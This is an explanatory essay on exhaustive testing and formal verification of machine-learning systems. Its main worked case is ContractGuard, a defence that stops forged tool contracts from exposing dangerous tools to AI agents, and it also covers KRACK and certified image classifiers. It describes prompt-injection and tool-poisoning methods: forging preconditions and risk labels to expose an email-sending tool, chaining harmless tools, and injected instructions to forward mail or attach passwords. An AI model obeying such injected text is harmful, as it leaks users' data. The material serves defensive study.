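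Small networks can also be hard to verify. The competition included two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a wrong claim that a network was safe would probably have gone unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find an attack. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

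A verifier's code can contain mistakes even if its method is sound. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI model write it in two months.

Larger perturbations are harder to defend against and to certify. On standard small colour images, a classifier trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 66%, and one of the same design trained for 8/255 had 35%. Across six classifiers trained for provable robustness, α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 tasks. Memory can also run out. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a network whose parameters take up 1.5 megabytes, for which case splitting needed about 1.5 gigabytes.

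These methods fall well short of handling large language models. Transformers use exponentials and division, which don't break down into on-or-off cases as ReLU does. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that solvers for linear arithmetic can't encode these operations exactly, and computes bounds on them instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether small numerical perturbations could change the next word that GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, ranks as most likely. The check relies on a quantity that the researchers measured and then doubled for safety, so passing it isn't strictly a proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) contains proofs, but they cover 1,280 fixed prompts and a modified model, and the paper states that they don't apply to the original GPT-2.

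Even a proof about small numerical changes wouldn't cover prompt injection, in which the attacker can write whole paragraphs.

### Replacing the model with one that always obeys

Nobody can calculate what a large language model will do with every possible email. A tester can sometimes avoid this problem by assuming the worst about the model and checking only the software around it. This is an over-approximation, which replaces a component with one that can do everything the original can and possibly more. If the system is safe with the replacement, it's also safe with the original. Interval bounds are over-approximations too, since the range from 0 to 2 contains every output the two-neuron network can produce.

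The always-obeying agent that Iyer and Suresh Babu used in place of a language model is one such replacement. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarize the inbox. The program around the model, called the interface, offers only two tools for this task, one that lists messages and one that opens them. If a message contains the instruction "forward all invoices to this address", the agent will try to obey, but it has no tool that can send anything.

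This result holds for any model, including future ones. At each point in the task, the interface allows certain tool calls and blocks all others, so every run is a sequence of allowed calls, regardless of how the model was trained or what it has read. With the right injected text, an attacker can make the obeying agent carry out any of these sequences. So if no injected text can make the obeying agent do harm, no model can do harm through its tools.

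The tester has to let the obeying agent try every allowed call, with every allowed argument, at every point. If the agent receives only a benchmark's instructions, it will make only the calls they request. A real model might misread an instruction and make a call that the test didn't cover.

The method also makes several demands on the interface:

- The model must have no other way to act. If the email assistant can also open web pages, it can leak an invoice by putting the text into a web address, even without a tool for sending email.
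- The interface must decide what to allow without relying on the model's judgement or on untrusted text. If the model chooses its own tools after reading the inbox, an attacker can influence the choice.
- It must check the arguments as well as the tool. An email tool that can write only to the user is much safer than one that can write to anyone.
- The information it uses must be correct. Iyer and Suresh Babu's interface reads each tool's contract, the declared record of what the tool needs, does, risks and requires by way of authorization, so a false contract can lead it to offer a dangerous tool.

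Even then, the guarantee covers only tool calls. The assistant's summary reaches the user as ordinary text, and an injected message could still make it false.

The method can also reject systems that are safe in practice. If the user asks the assistant to read an invoice and pay it, the interface has to offer a payment tool, and the obeying agent will pay any account that an attacker names. The system then fails the test, even if the real model would ignore every such instruction. Recent models resist most of the attacks people try on them, but the test doesn't account for this. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods based on over-approximation "can make stupid mistakes" when the approximation is too coarse, but adds that they work well in practice.

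A developer whose system fails this test can restrict the interface further, for example by allowing payments only to accounts the user has already saved. The assistant then can't pay a new supplier, even when the invoice is genuine.

### What restricted agents lose

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that formal limits on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measures this tradeoff for one design, which enforces its limits outside the model. In interactive use, the limits lowered usefulness by 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. A company might accept that loss for an agent that handles payments but not for one that drafts meeting notes.

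To test the design's security, the researchers assumed the attacker had already taken over the model. For 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks, they inserted the attacker's tool call into the run just after the first legitimate call. As with the obeying agent, the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists persuasion. However, the inserted calls came from the benchmark, so the test covers only a sample of what a compromised model could do. An attacker could choose a different call or make it later in the task.

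*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves the limits into the operating system. Its agent runs in an isolated compartment on seL4, a kernel (the central program that controls what other programs may do). The compartment has permissions for particular functions, and the kernel blocks calls to any others, even if the model fully follows injected instructions. The AgentDojo experiments use the same prompt with and without restrictions, including the full list of functions, so a difference in results comes from the permissions. But the agent needs permission for every function the user's task requires, and permissions alone don't stop an attacker from misusing those functions.

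Other designs give up the guarantee to keep the agent more useful. *Twin Agent* (2026) divides the work between an agent that explores untrusted material and one that acts. The exploring agent can pass on only compact hints, and the size limit determines how much security the user trades for usefulness. In experiments, the system kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced attack success. According to the paper, the system has no formal guarantee, and stronger attacks might succeed.

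Keeping hints short doesn't guarantee that the acting agent is safe for every possible hint, because some of the attacker's influence may still get through. If each hint had to be one of 256 fixed options, a tester could try all of them, but the exploring agent could pass on very little of what it found.

### Testing only small attacks

A tester can also cover every attack up to a certain size. If the attacker may misspell at most two words of "the movie was miserable", the number of variants falls from 431,842,320 to 164,843. At a thousand tests per second, checking them all takes under three minutes. For the film reviews, the same limit reduces the average from about 10⁹⁷ variants to 5 million.

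The result covers every attack within the limit, but it doesn't cover an attacker who misspells three words. Jones and colleagues could check how much such limits matter because they could calculate robust accuracy exactly. On each of their six tasks, an attacker who changed only four words could do as much damage as one who changed every word. Without the exact figure, a tester wouldn't know how high to set the limit.

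A limit on attack size is more useful if the system enforces it. If a program rejects every request that changes more than two settings, a test of all one- and two-setting changes covers everything an attacker can get past that check.

Software testers often use a method that needs fewer tests because it covers every combination of settings for any t choices without a separate test for each combination. The attacker with eight yes-or-no choices has 256 configurations. For t = 2, it has 28 pairs of choices with four possible settings each, which makes 112 combinations to cover. A single test covers 28 of them, one for each pair, and six well-chosen tests cover all 112.

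In the first test, all eight choices are "no", which covers "no" with "no" for every pair. Each choice is then "yes" in three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each choice. There are ten ways to pick three tests out of five, which is enough for eight choices. Any two of these sets share at least one test, in which both choices are "yes". Because the sets are different but the same size, each also includes a test that the other doesn't, which covers "yes" with "no" and "no" with "yes".

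But six tests can't cover all combinations of three choices. Three yes-or-no choices have eight possible settings, so six tests miss at least two of them for every group of three. If only one of the 256 configurations works, and each is equally likely to be the one, the six tests have a 2.3% chance of including it.

*TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. That may be reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker who knows which tests the developers ran can look for a combination they left out.

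Testers also have to leave out combinations that can't occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 36 combinations, of which 34 are valid. A planned test that includes either invalid combination can't run, so the other pairs it was meant to cover remain untested unless another test includes them.

The coverage of an all-pairs test also depends on how the tester divides up the attacker's options. *M³-Test* (2026) discusses this for models that answer questions about images, where an attacker can alter both the image and the question. Suppose there are three kinds of change to each, at four strengths, which makes 12 versions of the image and 12 of the question. A tester who treats the image version and the question version as two choices has to run all 144 combinations to cover every pair. If the tester instead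 treats kind and strength as separate choices, there are four choices, and 16 tests are enough. Both testers can report that they covered 100% of pairs, although the second has left out 128 of the 144 possible attacks. *M³-Test* also ran its complete set of combinations, which made it possible to count the failures that a smaller set of tests had missed.

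## A worked case: testing every forgery of an AI agent's tool contracts

In June 2026, Iyer and Suresh Babu published ContractGuard, a defence for AI agents that they tested against 256 forged contracts for each of eight dangerous tools. It protects a gate, a program that uses the tools' contracts to decide at each step which tools an agent can see and call. An attacker who falsifies a contract can therefore get a dangerous tool past the gate, however well the language model resists persuasion.

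No forgery succeeded against the full defence, and Iyer and Suresh Babu call this a guarantee over the whole modelled space rather than an estimate from a sample.

### How the gate chooses which tools to show

The same two researchers developed the gate in two earlier papers. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) started from a reliability problem. An agent with 100 visible tools sometimes picks the wrong one, so they showed the agent only the tool it needed next.

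To find that tool, the program uses two fields of each contract. The preconditions list the facts an agent must have before it can use the tool, and the effects list the facts the tool adds. Suppose a user writes "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The agent starts with the date, a description of the event and the new time. The tool that updates an event also requires the event's ID, which the search tool can supply. The program tries one-step plans, then two-step plans, and finds that the shortest plan that reaches the goal is to search and then update. The agent first sees only the search tool, then only the update tool, and never sees the tools that create or delete events.

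This method shows a dangerous tool whenever one is on the shortest route. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) therefore adds two more fields. The first gives the tool's risk level, which is low for reading a file, medium for moving a calendar event, and high for sending an email or transferring money. The second lists the authorizations the tool requires, such as "recipient confirmed" for the tool that sends email.

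The gate uses the risk level first when it picks the cheapest route to the goal:

cost of a route = number of steps + λ × total risk penalty

The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. The operator sets λ, which is 2 by default, so one high-risk step counts as much as nine low-risk steps. The gate then checks the next tool on the chosen route. If its risk is medium or high and its authorization is missing, the gate hides it and shows a tool that can obtain the authorization, for example by requesting confirmation from the user. If no trusted tool can do that, the gate keeps the original tool hidden and requests help.

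For the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it", the agent sees the sending tool only at the last step, after an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. For "Summarize Dana's budget email", it never sees the sending tool. If the email contains an injected instruction to forward the thread, the agent can't carry it out, as long as the platform refuses calls to hidden tools.

Iyer and Babu tested the gate on 80 tasks designed to make a dangerous tool look useful. They used the always-obeying agent from the last section and worded each injected instruction in three ways. With all 100 tools visible, the injections succeeded every time. When the agent saw only the next tool on the shortest route, chosen without regard to risk, the injections succeeded 25% of the time, because a dangerous tool offered a shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks. With the gate, the injections never succeeded,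 and the agent still completed every task. With λ at 0.5, the injections also failed, but the gate blocked half of the tasks that really needed a dangerous tool.

### Why forged effects open the gate

The gate can't check whether a contract is true, and tools often come from outside suppliers. A server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026).

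When a user asks for a summary of Dana's email, the legitimate route takes three steps, which are to search, read and summarize. Suppose an attacker rewrites the sending tool's contract so that it requires only what the agent has at the start, includes "summary ready" as an effect and lists the risk as low. The gate now finds a route that takes one step, and it doesn't ask for authorization because the contract lists the risk as low. The agent sees only the tool that sends email, and an injected instruction can tell it what to send.

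Lowering the risk label alone wouldn't work here, because the contract would still list no effect that helps to produce a summary. The tool would stay off the route, and the agent wouldn't see it. Forging only the effects would fail too. The tool would still need a draft to send, so a route using it would take four steps (searching, reading, drafting and sending), while the honest route takes three.

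Iyer and Suresh Babu measured this by forging parts of the contract separately, with no defence except the gate:

| Forged part of the contract | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects together | 1.00 |
| Risk label alone | 0.25 |
| Authorization alone | 0.25 |
| Preconditions alone | 0.00 |
| Effects alone | 0.00 |

They conclude that defenders should protect the preconditions and effects first. However, another of their experiments gives 0.00 for the risk label alone, across all eight tools and every level of defence. Neither passage mentions the other figure. The 0.00 comes from tests in which the dangerous tool was off the route, so the 0.25 probably includes cases in which it was already on the route. In those cases, a false "low" label removes both the penalty and the need for authorization. The gate's original benchmark had the same share of tasks with a dangerous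 shortcut, 20 in 80, but that may be a coincidence. The ContractGuard figure is an average over eight tools, so 0.25 could mean that the attack worked on two of them. Either way, the 0.00 doesn't show that risk labels can go unprotected.

The 1.00 in the first row is also hard to explain. If the sending tool kept its "high" label, the forged route in the example would cost 9 and the gate should choose the honest one. Iyer and Suresh Babu also found that their shortcut forgery succeeded every time, even with λ at 100. Under the gate's published formula, that can happen only if the attacker also lowers the risk label or if every honest route also needs a high-risk tool. If the attacker did lower the label, the label matters more than the table suggests.

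### The three checks

ContractGuard sits between the gate and the registry, which lists the tools and their contracts. Its root of trust is a signed copy of the original registry. A root of trust is the component that a defence treats as uncorrupted and checks everything else against.

ContractGuard first checks signatures. It removes any tool that isn't in the trusted copy, and if someone untrusted has signed a known tool's contract, it replaces that contract with the trusted version. This stops the forged sending tool, as long as the attacker had to sign the forgery.

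A false contract can also have a trusted signature, for example if the registry's operators signed it by mistake. So the second check ignores the signature and compares the contract's contents with a trusted copy. For every known tool, it restores the preconditions, effects, risk level and authorization from that copy. This stops an attack in which the contract for a harmless-looking tool lists an authorization the tool isn't allowed to give. Without the check, the agent could use that tool, and the gate would then treat a dangerous tool as authorized.

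Even with an honest contract, a tool can misbehave when it runs. A file reader might return a file's text along with the fact "payment confirmed", which its contract doesn't mention. The third check drops any fact the contract doesn't list, so the gate can't use it. This check happens after the tool has run, so it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote one attack for each check and found that every check was necessary:

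| Attack | No checks | Signatures | Signatures and comparison | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False contract signed by the attacker | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| False authorization with a trusted signature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Undeclared authorization at run time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each zero in the two middle columns applies only to the attack in that row. An attacker who knows the third check is missing will use the run-time attack, so a system with two checks is as vulnerable to this attacker as a system with none.

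A defence could also score zero by hiding every tool. Iyer and Suresh Babu ruled this out by running the ordinary tasks with honest contracts. ContractGuard removed no tools, and the agent completed every task at every level. The benchmark doesn't measure the delay the checks would add in a real system.

### Building the list of forgeries

The three written attacks cover only combinations the researchers had thought of. To cover the rest, they listed seven choices the attacker can make and tried every combination. Five choices concern the contract of the dangerous tool, called the target. Another concerns a second tool, the carrier, which can supply a false authorization for the target.

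| Attacker's choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the target's contract | The registry or the attacker | 2 |
| Target's preconditions | Honest, or already met at the start | 2 |
| Target's effects | Honest, or including the user's goal | 2 |
| Target's risk label | Honest or lowered | 2 |
| Target's authorization | Honest or deleted | 2 |
| Carrier's false authorization | None, in its contract, at run time, or both | 4 |
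| When the injected instruction arrives | At the start, or at the step aimed at the target | 2 |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 256 configurations for each target, or 2,048 for the eight targets. Iyer and Suresh Babu count 6,144 possible runs at each level of defence because they planned to test every configuration with three wordings of the injected instruction. The wording can't affect an agent that obeys every instruction it can carry out, so the larger number doesn't make the test stronger.

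The simulated tools are as predictable as the agent, so one run settles each configuration. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the target.

### What the search found

For each target, the search looked for the forgery that worked best against the checks in place, and stopped once it found one that succeeded with all three wordings. The table gives the worst-case success rate across the eight targets, corrected for attacks that would have succeeded without any forgery.

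| Checks in place | Worst-case success rate | Configurations run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 30 |
| Signatures | 1.00 | 30 |
| Signatures and comparison | 1.00 | 44 |
| All three | 0.00 | 1,794 |

The first three rows needed few runs because the search quickly found a working forgery. With all three checks, no forgery succeeded on seven of the targets, so the search ran all 256 configurations for each. Those seven targets account for 1,792 of the 1,794 runs.

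The other two runs were for a tool that transfers funds. In its test task, the agent can obtain the authorization legitimately, so the gate eventually shows the tool even when every contract is honest. An obedient agent will then follow an injected instruction to call it. To isolate the effect of forgery, Iyer and Suresh Babu subtract the attack's success rate with honest contracts from its success rate with forged ones. For this tool both rates are 1, so the difference is 0.

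The subtraction makes sense for measuring how much an attacker gains by forging contracts. But the payment tool scores zero even with no checks, so its zero with all three checks isn't evidence that ContractGuard works. The search also left 254 of the payment tool's configurations untested, so the exhaustive result covers seven tools. Iyer and Babu say the gate doesn't prevent harmful arguments to an authorized tool, so an attacker might not need a forgery to misuse the payment tool. An injected instruction could make the agent change the recipient after the user approves a payment.

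### A flaw in an earlier version

The early version of ContractGuard that the search defeated had a narrower second check. It checked only whether a tool was listed as producing authorizations it wasn't allowed to give, and didn't compare the rest of the contract with the trusted copy.

The successful forgery kept the trusted signature and deleted the authorization that the dangerous tool required. The signature check found a trusted signer, and the second check found no false authorization among the tool's effects. The gate showed the tool because it was on the route to the goal and no longer required an authorization. Iyer and Suresh Babu then widened the second check so that it restores all four fields.

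A tester who relied on the written attacks might have wrongly concluded that authorization fields needed no protection. In those tests, deleting only the authorization never worked, because the target was always off the route.

A small random sample would probably have found the flaw too. Of the 256 configurations, 64 combine a trusted signature with a deleted authorization, so a random sample of ten would have included at least one of these about 95% of the time, although the attack may also have depended on the other choices. The complete list was more useful after the redesign, when the researchers wanted to know whether any of the 256 forgeries still worked.

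### Why the zero follows from the design

With all three checks in place, we can work out the result without running the search. The first five choices in the grid change the target's signature or one of its four fields, and ContractGuard restores those fields from the trusted copy. It does the same for the carrier's contract, and it drops any undeclared authorization the carrier returns at run time. The gate therefore receives the same contracts and facts as it would with no forgery, whatever the attacker chooses. With honest contracts, the gate never shows any of the seven targets, so the agent can't call them.

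The 256 configurations for each target are therefore effectively the same case when they reach the gate, differing only in when the injected instruction arrives. Running them all mainly checks that the code restores the fields and drops the undeclared facts as intended, which is useful because a programming mistake could leave one field unprotected.

Iyer and Suresh Babu present the search as their strongest result and give the argument from the design later. They call the steps of that argument "design invariants" rather than theorems, because the steps depend on an uncorrupted trusted copy and apply to a simplified model of an agent. However, I would put the argument from the design first if the question is how many forgeries the evidence covers.

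The argument applies to any change to the four fields in any number of contracts, while the search covers 1,792 forgeries that each involve at most two tools.

The search could therefore miss a bug that the argument assumes doesn't exist. Suppose ContractGuard restored only the first two forged contracts it found. Every attack in the grid would still fail, because none forges more than the target and the carrier, but an attacker who forged three contracts might succeed. A more direct test would forge many contracts at random and check that ContractGuard's output always matches the trusted copy.

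### The test with six language models

Iyer and Suresh Babu also replaced the obedient program with six real language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-OSS-120B and Amazon Nova Premier. They used two of the written attacks, the shortcut forgery and the undeclared authorization at run time. They ran 24 trials for each model, attack and level of defence, one for each combination of eight targets and three wordings. With no checks, the shortcut forgery succeeded in 100% of trials and the run-time attack in 88%, and these rates were the same for all six models. With all three checks, neither attack succeeded in any of the 288 trials.

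They attribute the 88% to the payment tool, which scores zero after the subtraction, leaving 21 successes out of 24. The same correction should also have limited the shortcut forgery to 88% if both attacks used the same tasks, so its 100% suggests that the tasks differed.

This test covers only a sample of models and attacks. If the 24 trials were independent, zero successes would give an upper limit of 11.7% on the success rate. They probably weren't, because each target appears three times with slightly different wording, and the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. If we instead count ContractGuard's eight targets as the independent trials, the upper limit rises to 31%. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, show how misleading a count of runs can be. They audited one of their own experiments and found that its 10,200 runs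 contained only 180 distinct requests to the models, and repeating a request always gave the same output.

As long as the platform refuses calls to hidden tools, the design keeps the success rate at zero for any model, which is a much stronger result than either limit. The 288 failed attacks add a check that the software does hide the tools when a commercial model is connected to it.

The trials with no checks are more informative about the models, since they confirm that real models will call a dangerous tool after a forgery has exposed it. But the gate usually shows one tool at a time, and in an earlier test with seven models, Iyer and Babu required the model to pick a tool wherever the service allowed this. If they did the same here, a model that saw only the dangerous tool had to call it, which would explain why all six models had the same success rates.

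### What the grid leaves out

The grid includes only two versions of the target's effects, the honest one and one that adds the user's goal. If the agent's state could contain just 20 different facts, a tool could have 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of effects. The grid also includes no forgery of more than two tools at once. Real attackers may spread an attack across more tools, and Ahmed and Abbas mention an attack called ShareLock that is split across the descriptions of several tools. For forged contract fields, the argument from the design covers both gaps, but it doesn't cover the attacks below.

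One attack is to persuade the agent through the free text in a tool's description, which isn't among the four fields that the gate uses and the second check restores. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a report to a colleague. The gate will eventually show the sending tool, and a false description could tell the agent to attach a file of passwords, even though every field the gate checks is correct.

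Whether this works depends heavily on the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attacks, most of them hidden in tool descriptions. The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 38.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. These three models had identical results in the ContractGuard test because the attacks changed which tools the models could see. We can infer very little from the zero successes there about how the same models respond to persuasive text.

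The grid also leaves out harm from a chain of tools that are harmless on their own. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects any containing "rm", the instruction that deletes files. An attacker can write the forbidden command into a file with the first tool and then run that file with the second. Zha and colleagues looked for such chains in more than 10,000 servers and checked a sample of 20 reports by hand. They confirmed 19, and the last tool did not produce the harmful effect by itself in any of those.

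ContractGuard can't detect this kind of attack by restoring honest contracts, because the contracts may already be honest. Its risk labels describe one tool at a time, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that a tool that searches email is safe or dangerous depending on what else the agent can use.

To catch these attacks, a defence has to follow the data from one tool to the next. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary to an outsider. Each step passes its own permission check. The paper's defence attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When a tool combines data from several sources, the result may go only to destinations that all the sources allow, so the agent can't send the summary anywhere it couldn't send the document. On 82 tasks with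 five models, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%.

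## Attacks that are missing from the list

Iyer and Suresh Babu's grid of forged contracts didn't include persuasive tool descriptions or chains of harmless tools, so running the whole grid could not have revealed either problem. Every exhaustive test covers its perturbation space completely, but people decide what goes into that space and can leave out an attack that matters.

### Three ways to miss an attack

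Suppose a tester tries every look-alike spelling of "Viagra" on the list against a spam filter, and the filter blocks them all. A sender could still get the word through in several ways:

- The sender puts the word in an attached picture. The tester listed only text, so this is a channel nobody modelled.
- The sender uses a Greek letter that isn't in the tester's table of look-alikes. The tester did model spelling, but too coarsely.
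- The sender sets the display name to "Via" and the subject line to "gra". Many mail programs show the two side by side, so the reader sees the whole word, although each half is harmless alone. This attack is a combination of harmless steps.

Adding a column to the grid fixes a missing channel, and adding options to an existing column fixes a coarse description. A missing combination may only require the tester to run existing entries together.

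*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested a combination of attacks on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. ResNet-18 classified 76.08% of clean images correctly. Adding an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to mislead the classifier, reduced its accuracy to 29.78%. With both a patch and random noise, accuracy fell to between 1.64% and 3.40%, depending on the type of noise. A tester who tried patches and noise only separately would have missed those results.

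### How an attacker broke a proven Wi-Fi protocol

WPA2, a widely used protocol for securing Wi-Fi, has two main parts. A four-way handshake gives a device and an access point, usually a router, a fresh secret called the session key. An encryption protocol then uses that key to protect the traffic.

Researchers had proved both the handshake and the encryption secure. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) analysed the handshake. Other proofs covered the encryption, on the condition that a device never reuses a packet number with the same key. The packet number is a counter that goes up with every packet.

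The condition matters because the encryption turns the key and the packet number into a stream of random-looking digits and adds it to the message. In a simplified version with decimal digits and no carrying, the stream 5829 turns the message 4071 into 9890. If the device uses the same stream again, the message 1234 becomes 6053. An attacker who guesses that the first message was 4071 can subtract it from 9890 to get the stream, then subtract that from 6053 to read the second message. Network traffic contains many messages predictable enough to guess.

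In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make devices reuse packet numbers. The attack, known as KRACK, works like this:

1. The device and the access point exchange random numbers in messages 1 and 2, and both use them to calculate the session key.
2. The access point sends message 3. The device replies with message 4, installs the key and sets its packet number to the starting value.
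3. The device starts sending encrypted packets. Meanwhile, the attacker blocks message 4.
4. The access point assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
5. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet number. Its next packets reuse numbers it has already used with that key.

To block message 4, the attacker has to relay the traffic between the client and the access point. The session key depends on their hardware addresses, so the attacker sets up a copy of the access point with the same address on a different radio channel.

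*Key Reinstallation Attacks* reports that the damage depended on the encryption protocol. An attacker could decrypt and replay packets under the most common protocol, and could also forge them under two others. Some Linux and Android devices installed an all-zero key, which was worse. Every Wi-Fi device that Vanhoef and Piessens tested was vulnerable to some variant. Windows and iOS 10 resisted the attack on the four-way handshake because they violated the standard by rejecting the repeated message 3.

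### Why the proofs and the attack were both correct

The handshake proof established that the session key stays secret and that each side is communicating with the right partner. Both results still hold under KRACK, since the attacker never learns the session key and can't impersonate either side in a handshake. But the proof didn't model when a device installs the key, so it didn't rule out the repeated installation that KRACK exploits.

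The encryption proofs are still valid, but for a different reason. They assume that packet numbers never repeat, and the attack makes them repeat. In the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that people had examined the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had examined the two combined.

On this account, KRACK is a combination of harmless steps. Resending a lost message is sensible, installing a key twice doesn't reveal it, and a new key should start with a fresh counter. But the 2005 model also described the handshake too coarsely. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identified three simplifications, any one of which would have been enough to hide the attack. The model ran each handshake straight through, leaving out many of the repeats and detours the standard allows. It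 also ignored the properties of the encryption and included only one of the packet counters.

Cremers and colleagues also found an error in the proof's model of Wi-Fi, which is worse than an omission. The proof relied on the group key's counter always rising, but in devices that follow the standard it doesn't. The claim about the session key was still true.

### A better model and a channel outside it

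Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix, and the IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens published new variants of the attack that got around both fixes. Some used devices' power-saving sleep mode, which the 2005 proof also hadn't modelled.

Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model, with repeated messages, key renewals and sleep mode. They made the pessimistic assumption that reusing a packet number reveals the key, and they also assumed an attacker who controls the whole network. They divided the proof into about 70 smaller statements and checked it with a program called Tamarin, which proved most of them automatically in around two hours on an eight-core machine. The session key stays secret if a device never resets the packet number of an installed key, and they found no other attack on the properties the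 analysis covered.

They also listed what the model left out, including individual implementations, the wider design of the Wi-Fi standard, and side channels, which are unintended clues such as timing. A year later, Vanhoef's *Fragment and Forge* reported three design flaws in that wider standard.

One attack exploits a Wi-Fi feature that packs several small packets into one frame, the unit that Wi-Fi transmits. A flag in the frame's header tells the receiver to unpack it, and by default the encryption doesn't protect that flag. An attacker who flips it makes the receiver split an ordinary packet in the wrong places. If the attacker has chosen the packet's contents carefully, one of the pieces is a packet the attacker wrote. Vanhoef used this to make victims' computers look up website addresses on a malicious server.

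Every device in the experiments was vulnerable to at least one attack in the paper, and the root cause of several flaws dated from Wi-Fi's release in 1997. Vanhoef thinks the flaws lasted so long partly because nobody considered the affected features part of Wi-Fi's core cryptography, so nobody analysed them formally. Tests could also miss the flaws, because ordinary Wi-Fi drivers can overwrite parts of a test frame without the programmer noticing. The attack then fails, and a vulnerable device looks secure.

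### Certified image classifiers and large, smooth changes

The attacks missing from the Wi-Fi proofs involved events and features. For image classifiers, researchers have usually been right to model attacks as changes to pixels but have included only small changes.

One way to certify a classifier is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and picks the label that gets the most votes. It then calculates a radius r within which no change to the image can alter the winning label:

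r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 0.64. The shares are estimated from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

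The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so brightening each one by 0.0116 produces a change of size 0.64. A brightness change of just over 1%, which a person would hardly notice, therefore reaches the full radius.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) took advantage of this with an attack that searched for changes that were large by this measure but smooth and balanced in colour. The attack also looked for altered images whose noisy copies would nearly all get the same wrong label, so that the system would certify the mistake. When the change had to be the same in all three colour channels, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of the images for which the classifier gave an answer. Without that restriction, it always succeeded.

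The certificates were still true. No image close to the altered one would get a different label, but the label was already wrong.

On small images with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural ones, so a user who trusted a large radius would have trusted the attacked images more. On larger images at the same noise level, the attacked images averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61, so the results don't fully support Ghiasi and colleagues' description of larger radii for attacked images as the general pattern.

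Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem applies to certificates in general. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different label. It doesn't show that the current label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. They imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% of the votes, which would get a certificate for every image but be useless. This does little harm in a laboratory, where testers know the correct labels and certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but someone using the classifier on new images doesn't have those labels.

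*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to update a classifier as new kinds of attack appear. It also describes an earlier proof that covers some of the attacks missing from the list. A certificate for attacks that limit the total change, together with one for attacks that limit the change to any single value, implies certificates for a whole family of distance measures. But even a slight rotation can change many pixels a lot, and Cullen and colleagues note that the usual threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

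*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the attacker's goal. Its attack changes an image until a person sees only coloured noise, but the classifier still gives the original label with almost complete confidence. The classifier kept the label every time, even though the changes were as large as the image content. A certificate doesn't protect against this attack, because it guarantees that the label will stay the same, and here the label should change.

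### The dispute over incomplete guarantees

Critics of this kind of guarantee think it can draw effort to the wrong problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that few real attackers of image classifiers need to keep their changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. In cryptography, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that presenting security results as theorems and proofs often makes papers confusing and misleading.

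Cullen and colleagues go further and suggest that certificates may provide "security theater". A company that believes its classifier has a guarantee may see no need for other protection. They add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search.

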